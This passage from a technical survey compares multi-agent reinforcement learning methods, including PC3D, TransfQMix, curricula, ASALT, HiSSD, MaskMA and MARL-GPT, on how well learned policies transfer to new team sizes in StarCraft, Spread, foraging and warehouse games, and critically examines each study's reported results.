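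The StarCraft battles used the same range of three to eight units in training and testing. Liu and colleagues made them harder by scattering the team and reducing its sight range. COPA won 26% of the battles with Zealots and Stalkers, REFIL won 13%, and REFIL with a full view every four steps won 22%, over three runs.

### Predicting the team's situation from one agent's history

In *PC3D*, Akman and Kucharski (2026) try to get some of the benefit of a coach without needing one when the agents act. Their method builds on MAPPO, an actor-critic method with a central critic and one policy network (the actor) shared by all agents. The team size varies between episodes but stays fixed within each one.

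The critic first encodes each agent's observation as a vector $e_j$, using the same weights for every agent. It then pools these encodings with stored, learned queries $q_k$, as in the Set Transformer (four or five of them, depending on the task):

$$z_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, e_j, \qquad \alpha_{kj} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_k \cdot e_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

An ordinary network turns the summary vectors $z_k$ into a single value estimate. Training adjusts the queries to reduce the error in that estimate, so the summaries should come to contain whatever helps predict the team's reward.

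A second attention step gives each agent its own share of the summary. Agent $i$'s encoding acts as the query, and the summary vectors serve as both keys and contents:

$$c_i = \sum_k \eta_{ik}\, z_k, \qquad \eta_{ik} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{e_i \cdot z_k}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

An agent can't compute $c_i$ when it acts, because that requires its teammates' observations, so the actor learns to predict it. A recurrent layer turns the agent's own history into a vector $h_i$, and a linear layer turns $h_i$ into an estimate $\hat{c}_i$. An extra loss, known as a distillation loss, penalises the distance between $\hat{c}_i$ and $c_i$. The penalty grows only linearly for large errors, so poor early estimates don't dominate training.

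The actor then uses the estimate to adjust its own features. Another linear layer turns $\hat{c}_i$ into a scale $s_i$ and a shift $b_i$, and a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly they apply:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i \odot (1 + g_i s_i) + g_i b_i$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. If one entry of $h_i$ is 2, its scale is 0.5 and its shift is 1, the adjusted entry is 2 with the gate closed, 3 with it half open and 4 with it fully open. The actor computes the gate from $h_i$ too, and only the reward trains the gate, so an agent can learn to ignore the estimate when it doesn't help.

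PC3D uses attention only in the critic, so the agents act without it. The actor's observation has the same length for every team size. In Spread, it contains the agent's own position and velocity, the three nearest landmarks and the three nearest teammates.

### Held-out sizes in three games

Akman and Kucharski tested PC3D on Spread and two other games. In level-based foraging, each agent and each piece of food on a 10 by 10 grid has a level, and agents next to a piece of food can collect it only if their combined level is high enough. In the robot warehouse, robots on a 20 by 10 grid fetch requested shelves and deliver them to goal cells. All robots receive a reward for each delivery. More robots can deliver more, but they also block each other in the aisles.

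The three baselines were IPPO, MAPPO and PIC-MAPPO. In IPPO, agents share weights but learn independently, each estimating future reward from its own observations. MAPPO's central critic has a slot for every agent in the largest team and masks the empty slots. PIC-MAPPO, inspired by the permutation-invariant critic PIC, uses a critic that ignores the order of the agents but takes a plain mean over their encodings. All four methods have recurrent actors and the same fixed-width observations, and were trained first on small teams and then on a growing mix of sizes.

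The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return over five training runs. Higher returns are better. Returns in Spread are negative, so the best are those closest to zero. Foraging returns are per agent and multiplied by 100.

| Game and team sizes | IPPO | MAPPO | PIC-MAPPO | PC3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, trained: 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 | −57.06 ± 1.6 | −42.45 ± 0.8 | −42.00 ± 0.5 | −39.90 ± 0.7 |
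| Spread, validation: 3, 5, 7 | −65.01 ± 2.0 | −51.96 ± 1.3 | −50.34 ± 0.9 | −48.09 ± 1.0 |
| Spread, held out: 9, 10 | −103.43 ± 2.6 | −86.13 ± 1.7 | −84.42 ± 1.3 | −79.18 ± 1.5 |
| Foraging, trained: 2, 4, 6 | 6.84 ± 1.4 | 5.61 ± 0.6 | 6.84 ± 1.4 | 7.91 ± 0.7 |
| Foraging, validation: 3, 5 | 3.98 ± 0.7 | 3.44 ± 0.5 | 3.76 ± 0.7 | 4.47 ± 0.3 |
| Foraging, held out: 7, 8 | 8.24 ± 0.6 | 7.91 ± 0.8 | 8.40 ± 1.1 | 8.98 ± 0.1 |
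| Warehouse, trained: 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.58 ± 1.5 | 1.07 ± 0.6 | 2.30 ± 1.4 | 3.58 ± 1.5 |
| Warehouse, validation: 3, 5, 7 | 2.58 ± 1.5 | 0.99 ± 0.6 | 2.22 ± 1.4 | 3.53 ± 1.5 |
| Warehouse, held out: 9, 10 | 6.17 ± 3.0 | 2.77 ± 1.6 | 5.67 ± 2.8 | 7.73 ± 2.7 |

Akman and Kucharski did not train on the validation sizes, but they used them to choose settings, so only the largest sizes were held out from both training and tuning.

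PC3D has the best average in every row, but its lead at held-out sizes mostly reflects better play at the trained sizes. In Spread, its penalty is 5% smaller than PIC-MAPPO's at the trained sizes and 6% smaller at the held-out ones. Its lead falls from 16% to 7% in foraging and from 56% to 36% in the warehouse. These results don't show that PC3D loses less performance than the other methods when the team grows. Measuring that loss would require networks trained with nine and ten agents, which the study doesn't include.

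PC3D's lead over PIC-MAPPO on held-out team sizes is also more certain in Spread than in the warehouse or in foraging. In Spread, the lead is about six times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between averages of five runs. In the other two, it is only slightly more than one standard error.

### What the ablations separate

Akman and Kucharski removed parts of PC3D and retrained it, again with five runs per version. One version kept the attention critic, the gate and the adjustment of features but dropped the distillation loss, so nothing pushed $\hat{c}_i$ towards the critic's summary. Another kept distillation but held the gate shut. These are the results at held-out sizes:

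| Version | Spread | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC3D | −79.18 ± 1.5 | 8.98 ± 0.1 | 7.73 ± 2.7 |
| No distillation | −80.65 ± 2.2 | 8.97 ± 0.4 | 6.14 ± 2.9 |
| Gate always closed | −82.95 ± 2.3 | 8.39 ± 0.5 | 5.43 ± 2.1 |
| PIC-MAPPO | −84.42 ± 1.3 | 8.40 ± 1.1 | 5.67 ± 2.8 |

A third version, with the gate always fully open, was competitive in foraging but weaker in the other two games.

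Akman and Kucharski conclude that the gains come from distillation and the gate together. The evidence is stronger for the gate, since closing it lowered the average in all three games. Dropping distillation made no difference in foraging, and the version without it kept about 70% of PC3D's lead over PIC-MAPPO in Spread. In that version $\hat{c}_i$ is just another hidden layer, so much of the gain may come from a more flexible actor. Distillation seems to matter most in the warehouse, but the difference there is smaller than its standard error.

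The last two rows of the table help isolate the effect of attention. With the gate closed, the critic's summary can't adjust the actor's features, so the main remaining difference from PIC-MAPPO is that the critic pools with learned queries instead of a mean. The two perform about equally in foraging and the warehouse, and the small gap in Spread could be chance. They also differ in two other ways. Distillation still trains the actor's recurrent layer, and the critics' inputs weren't always the same. Both pooling methods compute averages and so lose the number of agents, which the hyperparameter search could add back as an extra input. In Spread, it did so for PC3D but not for PIC-MAPPO, and in the warehouse it did the reverse.

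Akman and Kucharski also tried letting $\hat{c}_i$ change the weights of the actor's last layer through a hypernetwork. In Spread, this version did slightly better than PC3D at the trained sizes (−39.62) and slightly worse at the held-out ones (−80.58). In foraging, it did worse at every set of sizes. They suspect that the extra flexibility lets the actor learn adjustments that suit particular team sizes.

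### Transfer without attention over entities

IPPO is the most informative baseline on whether transfer needs attention, because it has neither attention nor a critic that sees the team. With nine and ten robots in the warehouse, it averaged 6.17, against 5.67 for PIC-MAPPO, whose set critic uses a mean. The difference is only about a quarter of its standard error, so it isn't evidence that independent learning is better, but IPPO's score does show that a set critic isn't necessary for that level of play at a new size. PC3D without distillation, whose critic uses attention instead of a mean, scored 6.14, about the same as IPPO.

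The comparison somewhat favors IPPO over the set critics. Akman and Kucharski tuned IPPO separately but took most of the settings for PIC-MAPPO and PC3D from MAPPO, the weakest method in the warehouse. As a result, IPPO's recurrent layer had 192 units there, while the others' had 32. With a larger recurrent layer, the set critics' actors might have outperformed IPPO.

In Spread, by contrast, IPPO was far behind both at the trained sizes and at nine and ten agents. Its penalty was 36% larger than PIC-MAPPO's at the trained sizes and 23% larger at the held-out sizes. A central critic thus helped agents learn the game, but there is no sign that it helped them carry what they learned to larger teams. MAPPO's slot-based critic did nearly as well as PIC-MAPPO's, so the critic didn't need to pool over a set.

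All four methods can run with larger teams because the observation has a fixed width. This also avoids some of the problems that attention has with growing sets. An agent in Spread that observes its three nearest teammates has three full slots in any team of four or more, so moving from eight agents to ten adds no rows and doesn't dilute the attention weights. Only the contents of the slots change, as neighbours get closer. The held-out teams are also only 25% larger than the largest trained team.

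The drawback of a fixed-width view is that the designer decides in advance what an agent may ignore. With ten landmarks, an agent that sees only the nearest three can't tell where to go if teammates have taken all three. With attention over every visible landmark, it could find a free one farther away. Similarly, in StarCraft, an agent with three enemy slots could not pick out a badly wounded fourth enemy to attack. A fixed-width view suits the warehouse better, if a robot mostly needs to know what is in the aisle around it.

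PC3D's experiments therefore show that transfer in some tasks doesn't require attention over entities, but not whether attention would improve it, because no actor in the study uses it. A direct test would train two actors with the same critic and the same mix of team sizes, one observing the three nearest entities of each kind and the other attending to all visible ones. A third actor, attending only to those same nearest entities, would separate the effect of attention from the effect of seeing more. COPA's results suggest that how much an agent sees matters, since a wider view raised attention QMIX's score on larger teams in one game and lowered it in the other.

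## Continuing training at the new size

Fine-tuning a trained network at a new team size can save time, because the network may reach a given level of play in fewer steps than one trained from scratch. It can also lead to better final play than a network trained from scratch would reach, however long it trained. These benefits don't always occur together. On an easy map, for example, nearly every method ends up winning almost every battle, so earlier training can only save time.

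The savings from continued training depend on whether the steps at the original team size are counted. Suppose a network trains for 2 million steps with five agents and then needs 1 million more with ten, while a new network needs 2.5 million with ten. Continuing saves 1.5 million steps if the five-agent network already existed, but takes half a million more than starting fresh if that network was trained only as preparation for ten agents.

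### UPDeT from three marines to seven

Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained UPDeT with three marines a side, then continued training it with five and seven. In a second experiment, they went straight from seven to three. They report that UPDeT needed at least 10 times fewer steps to converge than a recurrent network trained through the same changes in team size, and 100 times fewer than training from scratch.

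The recurrent network could not run on the new maps unchanged, so Hu, Zhu and colleagues kept the weights of its GRU and replaced its input and output layers with new ones that had random weights. At first, the GRU therefore received scrambled inputs, and its output led to arbitrary actions. The comparison shows the benefit of keeping all the weights, but not of attention in particular, since a network that sums its entity embeddings could also keep all its weights.

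The two ratios imply that even this partly random recurrent network converged about 10 times faster than UPDeT did from scratch. The old GRU may have helped, or recurrent networks may learn these easy maps faster. A recurrent network trained from scratch would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The factor of 100 is also hard to measure precisely. The stage with five marines lasted 500,000 steps. If training from scratch took that long, a hundredth of it would be 5,000 steps, and Hu, Zhu and colleagues tested their networks only every 2,000 steps. A ratio that large mostly means that UPDeT already played well before fine-tuning. These easy, evenly matched battles leave little room for better final performance.

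### TransfQMix in smaller but harder battles

Gallici and colleagues fine-tuned TransfQMix on two harder StarCraft maps and compared it with networks trained from scratch over 2 million steps. A network from 8m_vs_9m learned 5m_vs_6m faster than one trained from scratch. A network from 5s10z, where each side has five Stalkers and ten Zealots, reached a clearly better policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z than one trained from scratch. Both transfers were to a smaller team, so neither shows whether training in a small battle helps in a large one.

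The second result suggests a higher final level, but the comparison counts only steps on the target map. If the first stage lasted 2 million steps, like the other training runs, the fine-tuned network had twice as much training in total as the new network. A new network trained on 3s5z_vs_3s6z for 4 million steps might have caught up.

In both cases, the win rate started at the network's zero-shot level, fell during the first updates and then recovered. Gallici and colleagues attribute the drop to the weights adjusting rapidly to the new task. The mixer may be part of the cause, because TransfQMix's team value tends to grow with the number of agents, while StarCraft's rewards have the same scale on every map. If the agents' values and the mixer's weights kept their typical size, the team value would start at about five eighths of the right level after a move from eight marines to five. The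 first updates would then raise the values of whatever actions the agents had taken, including bad ones.

One could test this explanation by freezing the agents and training only the mixer for the first few thousand steps. If the dip disappeared, the scale of the team value would be the likely cause. Whatever the cause, a short fine-tuning run may leave the team worse than before.

### Early curricula, from 5 Immortals to 24 food collectors

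A curriculum moves through several team sizes in a set order. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *From Few to More*, trained StarCraft teams of 5, then 10, then 15 Immortals a side with a method called DyMA-CL. Their agent network, which has no attention, embeds every unit with shared weights and pools teammates and enemies separately. Agents attack a cell of a grid laid over the battlefield instead of a numbered enemy, so the number of actions doesn't depend on the number of enemies.

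They compared three ways of using what the smaller team had learned: starting the new network from the old weights, training it partly on recorded experience from the smaller battles, and penalizing it for departing from the old network's choices. Starting from the old weights worked best.

The whole curriculum took 7.5 million steps for independent learners. Wang and colleagues also trained independent learners directly with 15 Immortals for the same number of steps, and these never won. But this control used an ordinary network without pooling, so the difference in results could come partly from the architecture.

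A second experiment compared the same pooling networks with and without a curriculum. In MAgent, a simulated battlefield, armies grew from 10 to 50 soldiers a side in steps of ten. The table gives the average number of enemies killed, out of 50, without the curriculum and then with it, for four learning methods:

| Learning method | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 26.0 → 49.3 | 5.4 → 43.6 | 31.8 → 50.0 |
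| PPO | 1.1 → 38.3 | 0.3 → 23.7 | 4.2 → 22.8 |
| A2C | 17.1 → 44.6 | 25.2 → 43.8 | 36.4 → 47.7 |
| ACER | 4.8 → 9.7 | 4.8 → 12.6 | 4.2 → 9.1 |

The curriculum helped in all twelve cases, but no pooling rule was best throughout. The sum, which had been best in StarCraft, led here only with PPO. One reason may be that MAgent's agents received the numbers of teammates and enemies as separate inputs, which supplied information that a mean or maximum loses. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the networks without a curriculum received extra training to make up for the 14,250 steps the others spent in smaller battles.

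Long, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used attention in both the agents and the critics of MADDPG, an actor-critic method. Their plain curriculum doubles the team at each stage by copying every agent, then lets the copies learn separately. The evolutionary version keeps several teams, combines them in pairs, trains the combined teams and keeps the best. It selects among the combined teams because the best small team may not adapt best to a larger size.

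One of their games, food collection, is a version of Spread in which agents cover food locations instead of landmarks. All three methods in the table use the attention networks, and the score is the share of locations covered:

| Agents | From scratch | Plain curriculum | Evolutionary curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.723 |
| 6 | 0.488 | 0.588 | 0.662 |
| 12 | 0.424 | 0.550 | 0.552 |
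| 24 | 0.269 | 0.556 | 0.568 |

The networks trained from scratch received as many episodes as the curriculum used across all its stages, or 110,000 for 24 agents. At that size, gradually growing the team produced twice the coverage of training from scratch. Selection added only 0.012, although it required training six combined teams in parallel at every stage after the first.

The benefit was less consistent in smaller teams. In a game of sheep and wolves, Long and colleagues tested wolves trained by each method against the same sheep. With six sheep and four wolves, wolves trained with the plain curriculum earned 2.0, while those trained from scratch earned 2.6. With twelve sheep and eight wolves, the two scores were nearly equal. The curriculum's wolves did better only with 24 sheep and 16 wolves, earning 47.6 against 32.9. A curriculum seems most useful where learning from scratch starts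 to fail.

### Curricula with networks that fit any team

Gallici and colleagues trained one TransfQMix network on Spread with three, four, five and six agents in turn, for 500,000 steps at each size. It covered 88% of landmarks with three or four agents and 87% with five or six. These scores don't measure transfer to a new size, because the network had trained at all four sizes.

The curriculum ran for 2 million steps in total, the same as each training run at a single size. Compared with the network trained only at each size, it did worse with three or four agents and slightly better with five or six. The network trained only with four agents, which did best in the zero-shot tests, beat the curriculum at three of the four sizes. These results don't show that the curriculum produced a better general policy than training with four agents throughout.

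Park and colleagues gave SPECTra 30% of its training in five-against-five battles and the other 70% in the target battle. It did better than a network trained only in the target battle. Both networks trained for the same total number of steps, so extra training can't explain the gain. However, Park and colleagues used larger batches when training at five a side, and these may have helped if the curriculum used them too.

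Park and colleagues also moved networks from five a side to ten, once within the Protoss race and once from Terran to Zerg. SPECTra did well in both cases compared with HPN and UPDeT. Terran and Zerg units have feature vectors of the same length, so the network can still run after the change of race, but the unit-type codes change meaning. Good play after fine-tuning could mean that the network kept useful general skills or that it quickly learned the new codes. The transferred networks were compared only with each other, so the result doesn't show how much the Terran training helped over starting afresh on Zerg. The curves are also smoothed so heavily that a sudden change takes about 70 points to show half its size, which would hide a brief dip like TransfQMix's.

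A team may also need to divide its jobs differently as it grows. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes*, built a mixing network around $K$ roles:

$$Q_{tot} = b(s) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(s)\,\sigma\Big(b_k(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ik}\,Q_i\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ik} = 1$$

A shared network scores each agent for each role from that agent's own observation, and a softmax across the agents turns the scores into the weights $W_{ik}$. This part works with any number of agents. The other parameters come from the global state, as in QMIX, so they still require a fixed-length state encoding.

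An extra loss gives some roles different time horizons by training each of these roles' values to match future rewards discounted at that role's own rate. One role can then favour immediate kills while another favours the long-term defence of a base. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft battles where marines must protect their own buildings while attacking the enemy's, and increased the team from three marines to five and then nine. The method beat QMIX, DyMA-CL and ROMA, another role-based method, at both larger sizes.

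Without the extra loss, the nine marines didn't learn to win, even though they started from trained agent and mixing networks. The comparison with QMIX is uneven because the method's first phase trains the small team on expert demonstrations. In a related hunting game, the small team had 50 demonstrations before the move from four agents to eight. Testing the method without demonstrations would show how much of the gain comes from the change in team size.

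### When earlier training hurts

Earlier training can also make a network perform worse than one trained from scratch, which is called negative transfer. *ASALT* (Akula, Perepu and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by freezing the old networks and training a new one beside them. Adapters, like the one in MATES, convert the new task's observations and state into a form the old networks can use. The new network receives the original observations and the outputs of the old networks' hidden layers. Learned weights control how much it uses these outputs, so unhelpful ones can have little effect.

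The table compares ASALT with training from scratch over ten runs. The steps are those needed to reach 80% of the final reward.

| Earlier map → new map | Steps, ASALT | Steps, from scratch | Final win rate, ASALT | Final win rate, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m → 8m | 54,000 | 510,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 8m → 3m | 47,000 | 482,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3m → 10m_vs_11m | 380,000 | 1,250,000 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
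| 10m_vs_11m → corridor | 2,890,000 | 8,870,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

ASALT needed far fewer training steps on the new maps but hardly changed the final win rate. The reduction in computing time was smaller. On the move from three marines to eight, ASALT converged in 27 hours, not counting the time spent training the old networks, while training from scratch took 49. Reusing only the old policies gave a slightly better final result there than reusing the old critics as well. This fits the problem with TransfQMix's mixer, since estimates of a team's future reward may need more correction at a new size than the choice of actions does.

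Transfer most clearly hurt LA-QTransformer, an earlier transfer method that also accepts inputs of different lengths. After moving from 10m_vs_11m to corridor, where 6 Zealots fight 24 Zerglings, it ended with a win rate of 0.71, compared with 0.89 when trained from scratch. It also needed 11.8 million steps to reach 80% of its final reward, compared with 8.9 million from scratch.

A second case, from 3m to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, is less certain because Akula and colleagues report it in two tables with different results. LA-QTransformer's final win rate is 0.62 in one table, compared with 0.66 for training from scratch, and 0.46 in the other, compared with 0.68. The step counts also differ by a factor of ten because one table uses millions and the other hundreds of thousands.

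Both moves changed the kind of unit as well as the team size. When LA-QTransformer moved between marine maps, it finished close to a model trained from scratch, at 0.81 against 0.80 on 8m and 0.75 against 0.77 on 10m_vs_11m. So the harm seems to come more from tactics learned for a different kind of unit than from the change in team size.

Ordinary fine-tuning also led to lower final win rates than training from scratch in tests where the team stayed the same and only the number of enemies increased. Three Stalkers that had learned to fight three Zealots then faced four or five, and eight marines went from facing eight enemies to facing nine. Fine-tuning needed 22%, 6% and 7% fewer steps, but the final win rates were 3, 5 and 3 percentage points lower. The networks may have kept tactics that had worked against fewer enemies and not explored enough to replace them. These tests provide little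 evidence about adding teammates.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A gain from fine-tuning is weaker evidence of size generalisation than a good zero-shot score, because fine-tuning can replace a rule that fails at the new size. In the formation task, agents that learned to space themselves 72 degrees apart in a team of five would fail in a team of eight. But they can already approach the landmark and avoid collisions, so they may learn the eight-agent formation much faster than new agents would. Faster learning would show that some skills carried over, even though the spacing rule did not.

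Earlier training can help even when the old network cannot be used at the new size. ASALT, for example, trains a new network for each task but still learns faster after earlier training. Measuring how well the original policy handles the change therefore requires a zero-shot test, run before the first update at the new size.

To measure how much training with a smaller team first helps, an experimenter should train two copies of the same network for the same total number of steps. For example, if one trains for 1 million steps with five agents and then 2 million with ten, the other should train for all 3 million with ten. Both should use the same batch sizes and well-tuned settings. Reporting computing time also helps, because a step with ten agents takes more computation than one with five.

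A third network could train for its first million steps with ten agents on a different task with the same controls. If it then learned the target task just as quickly, the benefit would come from general training rather than anything specific to growing the team.

Testing the finished networks at another size without more training would show whether a curriculum also improves size generalisation. Long and colleagues did this by doubling their largest teams with copies of the trained agents. The evolutionary curriculum did much better than the plain curriculum and training from scratch in all three games. However, Long and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the worst method in each game got 0 and the best got 1, which shows how the methods compare but not how well any of them played.

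## Single models trained on many tasks, mostly from recorded play

In a curriculum, agents keep playing while the team grows. Another approach is to record games between armies of many sizes, train one network on all the recordings, and test it in battles missing from the recordings. Most of these networks embed each unit with shared weights, apply attention over the units, and pair each attack with its target, so the same weights can be trained on every recording.

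Learning from recordings alone is called offline learning. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023) argue in *Discovering Generalizable Multi-Agent Coordination Skills from Multi-Task Offline Data* that it suits real applications better, because letting agents practise every task takes a lot of resources. But the network never trains on the results of its own mistakes. If expert marines always fight in a tight group, the recordings don't show how to recover once the group has scattered. A network that plays slightly worse than the experts at a new team size may soon end up with a scattered group. It also can't try actions that are missing from the recordings, so if it overestimates the value of one, nothing corrects the estimate.

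*Hybrid Training for Enhanced Multi-task Generalization* (2024) argues more strongly for offline learning, stating that policies learned by interaction are limited to their training tasks unless fine-tuned. COPA and PC3D are counterexamples, since both learned by interaction and then played in larger teams without further training.

### Shared skills from recorded StarCraft battles

Zhang and colleagues' method, ODIS, first extracts a set of skills from the recorded states and joint actions of whole teams. Each skill is a vector that represents a pattern of coordinated behaviour. ODIS then trains the agents to choose the skills with the highest estimated value. The idea is that a skill such as concentrating fire should be useful in a battle of any size.

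Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, add a second kind of skill in their method, HiSSD. Each agent computes a common skill and a task-specific skill from its own observations. During training, a separate network predicts the next state of the whole battle from all the agents' common skills. The loss gives each recorded step the weight

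$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{r + \gamma V' - V}{\alpha}\Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the estimated value of the current situation, $V'$ is that of the predicted next one, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\alpha = 10$, a step that turned out 5 points better than expected counts 2.7 times as much as one that turned out 5 points worse. Common skills therefore come to represent moves that led to good results. The task-specific skills learn to tell the training battles apart, and a final network imitates the recorded actions using both skills.

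Both methods used the same recordings of QMIX teams. Expert recordings come from fully trained teams, and medium recordings from teams that won about half as often. The main test trained on three battles between marines: 3 against 3, 5 against 6, and 9 against 10. Four of the nine unseen battles lie within that range (4 against 4, 5 against 5, 7 against 8, and 8 against 9). The other five have 10 to 13 marines facing 10 to 15 enemies. These are the average win rates, in per cent, over five training runs:

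| Method | Expert data, within range | Expert data, larger | Medium data, within range | Medium data, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPDeT, adapted to recordings | 17 | 14 | 21 | 8 |
| Transformer imitation | 53 | 42 | 33 | 20 |
| ODIS | 57 | 40 | 45 | 26 |
| HiSSD | 70 | 55 | 49 | 46 |

Liu, Shu and colleagues report the scores of the best policies. If they picked the best policy separately for each battle, as their wording suggests, the unseen battles were not completely held out and the scores are somewhat too high.

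HiSSD sometimes did better in larger battles. With expert data, it won 86% of battles at 10 against 11, but 47% at 8 against 9 and 35% at 7 against 8. Its average in larger battles is lower because of the two in which the enemy had two extra marines, where it won 15% (10 against 12) and 1% (13 against 15). None of the training battles had a two-marine disadvantage. But these two battles may simply be very hard to win, and no network trained on them is available for comparison.

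Battles between equal armies give a clearer test of size. Here HiSSD trained with 3, 5 and 10 marines a side, and the unseen battles had 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 or 12:

| Recordings | Within range (4, 6–9 a side) | Larger (11–12 a side) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99% | 99% |
| Medium and expert mixed | 76% | 67% |
| Medium | 86% | 59% |
| From the training of the medium teams | 91% | 42% |

With expert recordings, going slightly beyond the trained range did not lower the win rate. With weaker recordings, the win rate was lower in the larger battles, although the results for medium data varied widely between runs. Another possible cause of the result in the last row is that its data set contains 3,603 games with three marines a side but only 571 with ten.

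The mix of units can matter more than their number. In a third set of battles, the training armies had two or three Stalkers and three to five Zealots. Trained on expert data, ODIS won 88% of battles with four Stalkers and six Zealots a side, more units than in any training battle. It won only 2.5% with one Stalker and five Zealots, although it had trained on battles with six units a side. HiSSD won 68% and 17% of these battles, respectively, and transformer imitation won 48% and 46%, so neither skill method was best in both.

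### MaskMA's sixty unseen maps

In *MaskMA*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to imitate experts on 11 StarCraft maps and tested it on 60 others. The recordings contain 10,000 expert games for most maps and 50,000 for two. The transformer receives the last ten states of every unit. To prepare agents for acting on a partial view, they hid randomly chosen units from each other's attention during training and also varied the share of hidden units at random. This masking resembles REFIL's random masks.

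MaskMA won 89% of battles on the training maps and 78% on the unseen ones when each unit could attend only to units it could see. MADT, an earlier transformer that imitates each agent separately, won 52% and 44% with the same training settings. MaskMA kept 87% of its training win rate on the unseen maps and MADT kept 84%, so most of MaskMA's lead on unseen maps comes from better play in general. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also removed MaskMA's main parts one at a time, but measured the effect only on the training maps. Without the random masks, the win rate fell from 89% to 42%, and without entity-paired actions it fell to 40%.

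Only six of the unseen maps are larger than anything in the training data, which included teams of up to 24 and battles of up to 66 units. MaskMA controls more than 24 units on three of these maps, and the two armies total more than 66 units on the other three.

| MaskMA's army | Enemy | Units in total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Banelings, 20 Zerglings | the same | 50 | 100% |
| 32 Zerglings | 1 Colossus | 33 | 95% |
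| 64 Zerglings | 2 Colossi | 66 | 56% |
| 1 Colossus, 8 Zealots | 64 Zerglings | 73 | 86% |
| 1 Colossus, 8 Zealots | 64 Zerglings, 2 Banelings | 75 | 66% |
| 1 Colossus, 8 Zealots | 64 Zerglings, 5 Banelings | 78 | 5% |

The average is 68%, compared with 79% on the other 54 maps. The last three rows suggest that size is not the main difficulty. Adding five Banelings increases the number of units by only 7%, but their explosions make the enemy much stronger.

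Some of the clearest failures to carry over to new team sizes were in small battles. MaskMA won 99% of battles with three Stalkers and five Zealots a side, which it had trained on, but only 9% with two Stalkers and three Zealots, even though these are the same kinds of unit in smaller numbers. The smaller battle is not hard to win, since the QMIX experts recorded for ODIS won 96% of their games there.

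The tests may also have given MaskMA's agents more information than they would have on their own. All units share one input, and the transformer has six layers, so information about an enemy that a marine can't see can reach it through a teammate's row. Attention QMIX uses a single attention layer to prevent this leak.

### One model for three different games

*MARL-GPT* (Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model with 7 million parameters on recordings of expert play from the games SMACv2, Google Research Football and POGEMA, the pathfinding game used to test MATES. The football tasks are full eleven-a-side matches and short set pieces such as corners. In POGEMA, agents must avoid collisions, and each receives a new goal when it reaches its current one. The recordings contain about 400 million steps from SMACv2, 100 million from football and 1 billion from POGEMA.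 The experts were specially trained networks in SMACv2 and football, and a planning program with access to the whole map in POGEMA.

Unlike the other networks here, MARL-GPT does not turn each entity into one row. It turns every single number in an observation into its own row:

$$x_i = L(o_i) + e_{\text{index}} + e_{\text{team}} + e_{\text{attribute}} + e_{\text{time}}$$

The linear layer $L$ is shared by all games, and the other four terms are learned vectors that describe what the number $o_i$ means. For the health of the second enemy one step ago, these vectors stand for "number 2", "enemy", "health" and "one step ago". A transformer processes all the rows and produces scores for a fixed list of 20 actions, and a mask removes the actions that the current game doesn't allow.

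At familiar team sizes, MARL-GPT matched the specialised experts in most tasks. Its SMACv2 win rates were within 5 percentage points of theirs in all six battles, and slightly higher in five. In football, it fell clearly behind only against the hardest opponent, winning 68% of matches to the expert's 94%. In POGEMA, agents using MARL-GPT reached 43% to 78% as many goals as those using the planner, and 9% to 23% fewer than those using MAPF-GPT, a transformer trained only for pathfinding.

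MARL-GPT also beat most of the offline methods that Nesterova and colleagues trained separately for each game, but those methods received the raw numbers without the four descriptive vectors. In shorter training runs of 10,000 steps, removing the vectors from MARL-GPT reduced its win rate from 53% to 41% in one SMACv2 battle, so the vectors probably account for part of its lead.

The tests with new team sizes were all in SMACv2. Nesterova and colleagues trained several versions of the model, and an asterisk marks battles that a version had not seen:

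| Training data | Terran 5 v 5 | Terran 7 v 7 | Terran 10 v 10 | Protoss 10 v 10 | Zerg 10 v 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams of five | 88% | 16%* | 0%* | 0%* | 1%* |
| Teams of five, no imitation loss | 80% | 60%* | 47%* | 8%* | 28%* |
| Teams of five and Terran 10 v 10 | 91% | 86%* | 83% | 61%* | 22%* |
| Teams of five, then fine-tuned on teams of ten | 92% | 88%* | 88% | 81% | 43% |

A model trained only with five agents almost never won with ten. Adding one ten-a-side battle to the training raised the win rate at seven a side, now within the trained range, from 16% to 86%.

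The encoding may have contributed to the failure at ten. In a team of five, no unit has the number 8, so the vector for "number 8" presumably keeps its random initial values, like the unused input slots of a conventional network. The outputs for attacking enemies 7 to 10 have the same problem. But the encoding can't be the whole explanation, because dropping the imitation loss raised the Terran win rate at ten a side from 0% to 47% with the same encoding. Perhaps imitating games with five or six enemies trained the model never to attack a higher-numbered one.

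### Breadth of data against architecture

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026) kept the network the same and varied the number of training tasks, which separates the effect of the data from that of the network. They used foraging, the robot warehouse, a StarCraft-like game called SMAX, and Connector, a routing game on a grid. Tasks within each game differed in the number of agents and in features such as layout or grid size.

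The network controls the whole team centrally. Agents choose one after another, each taking the earlier choices into account. The network has a slot for every possible agent and fills empty slots with zeros. Training shuffles real and absent agents among the slots, so every slot receives data even when teams are small.

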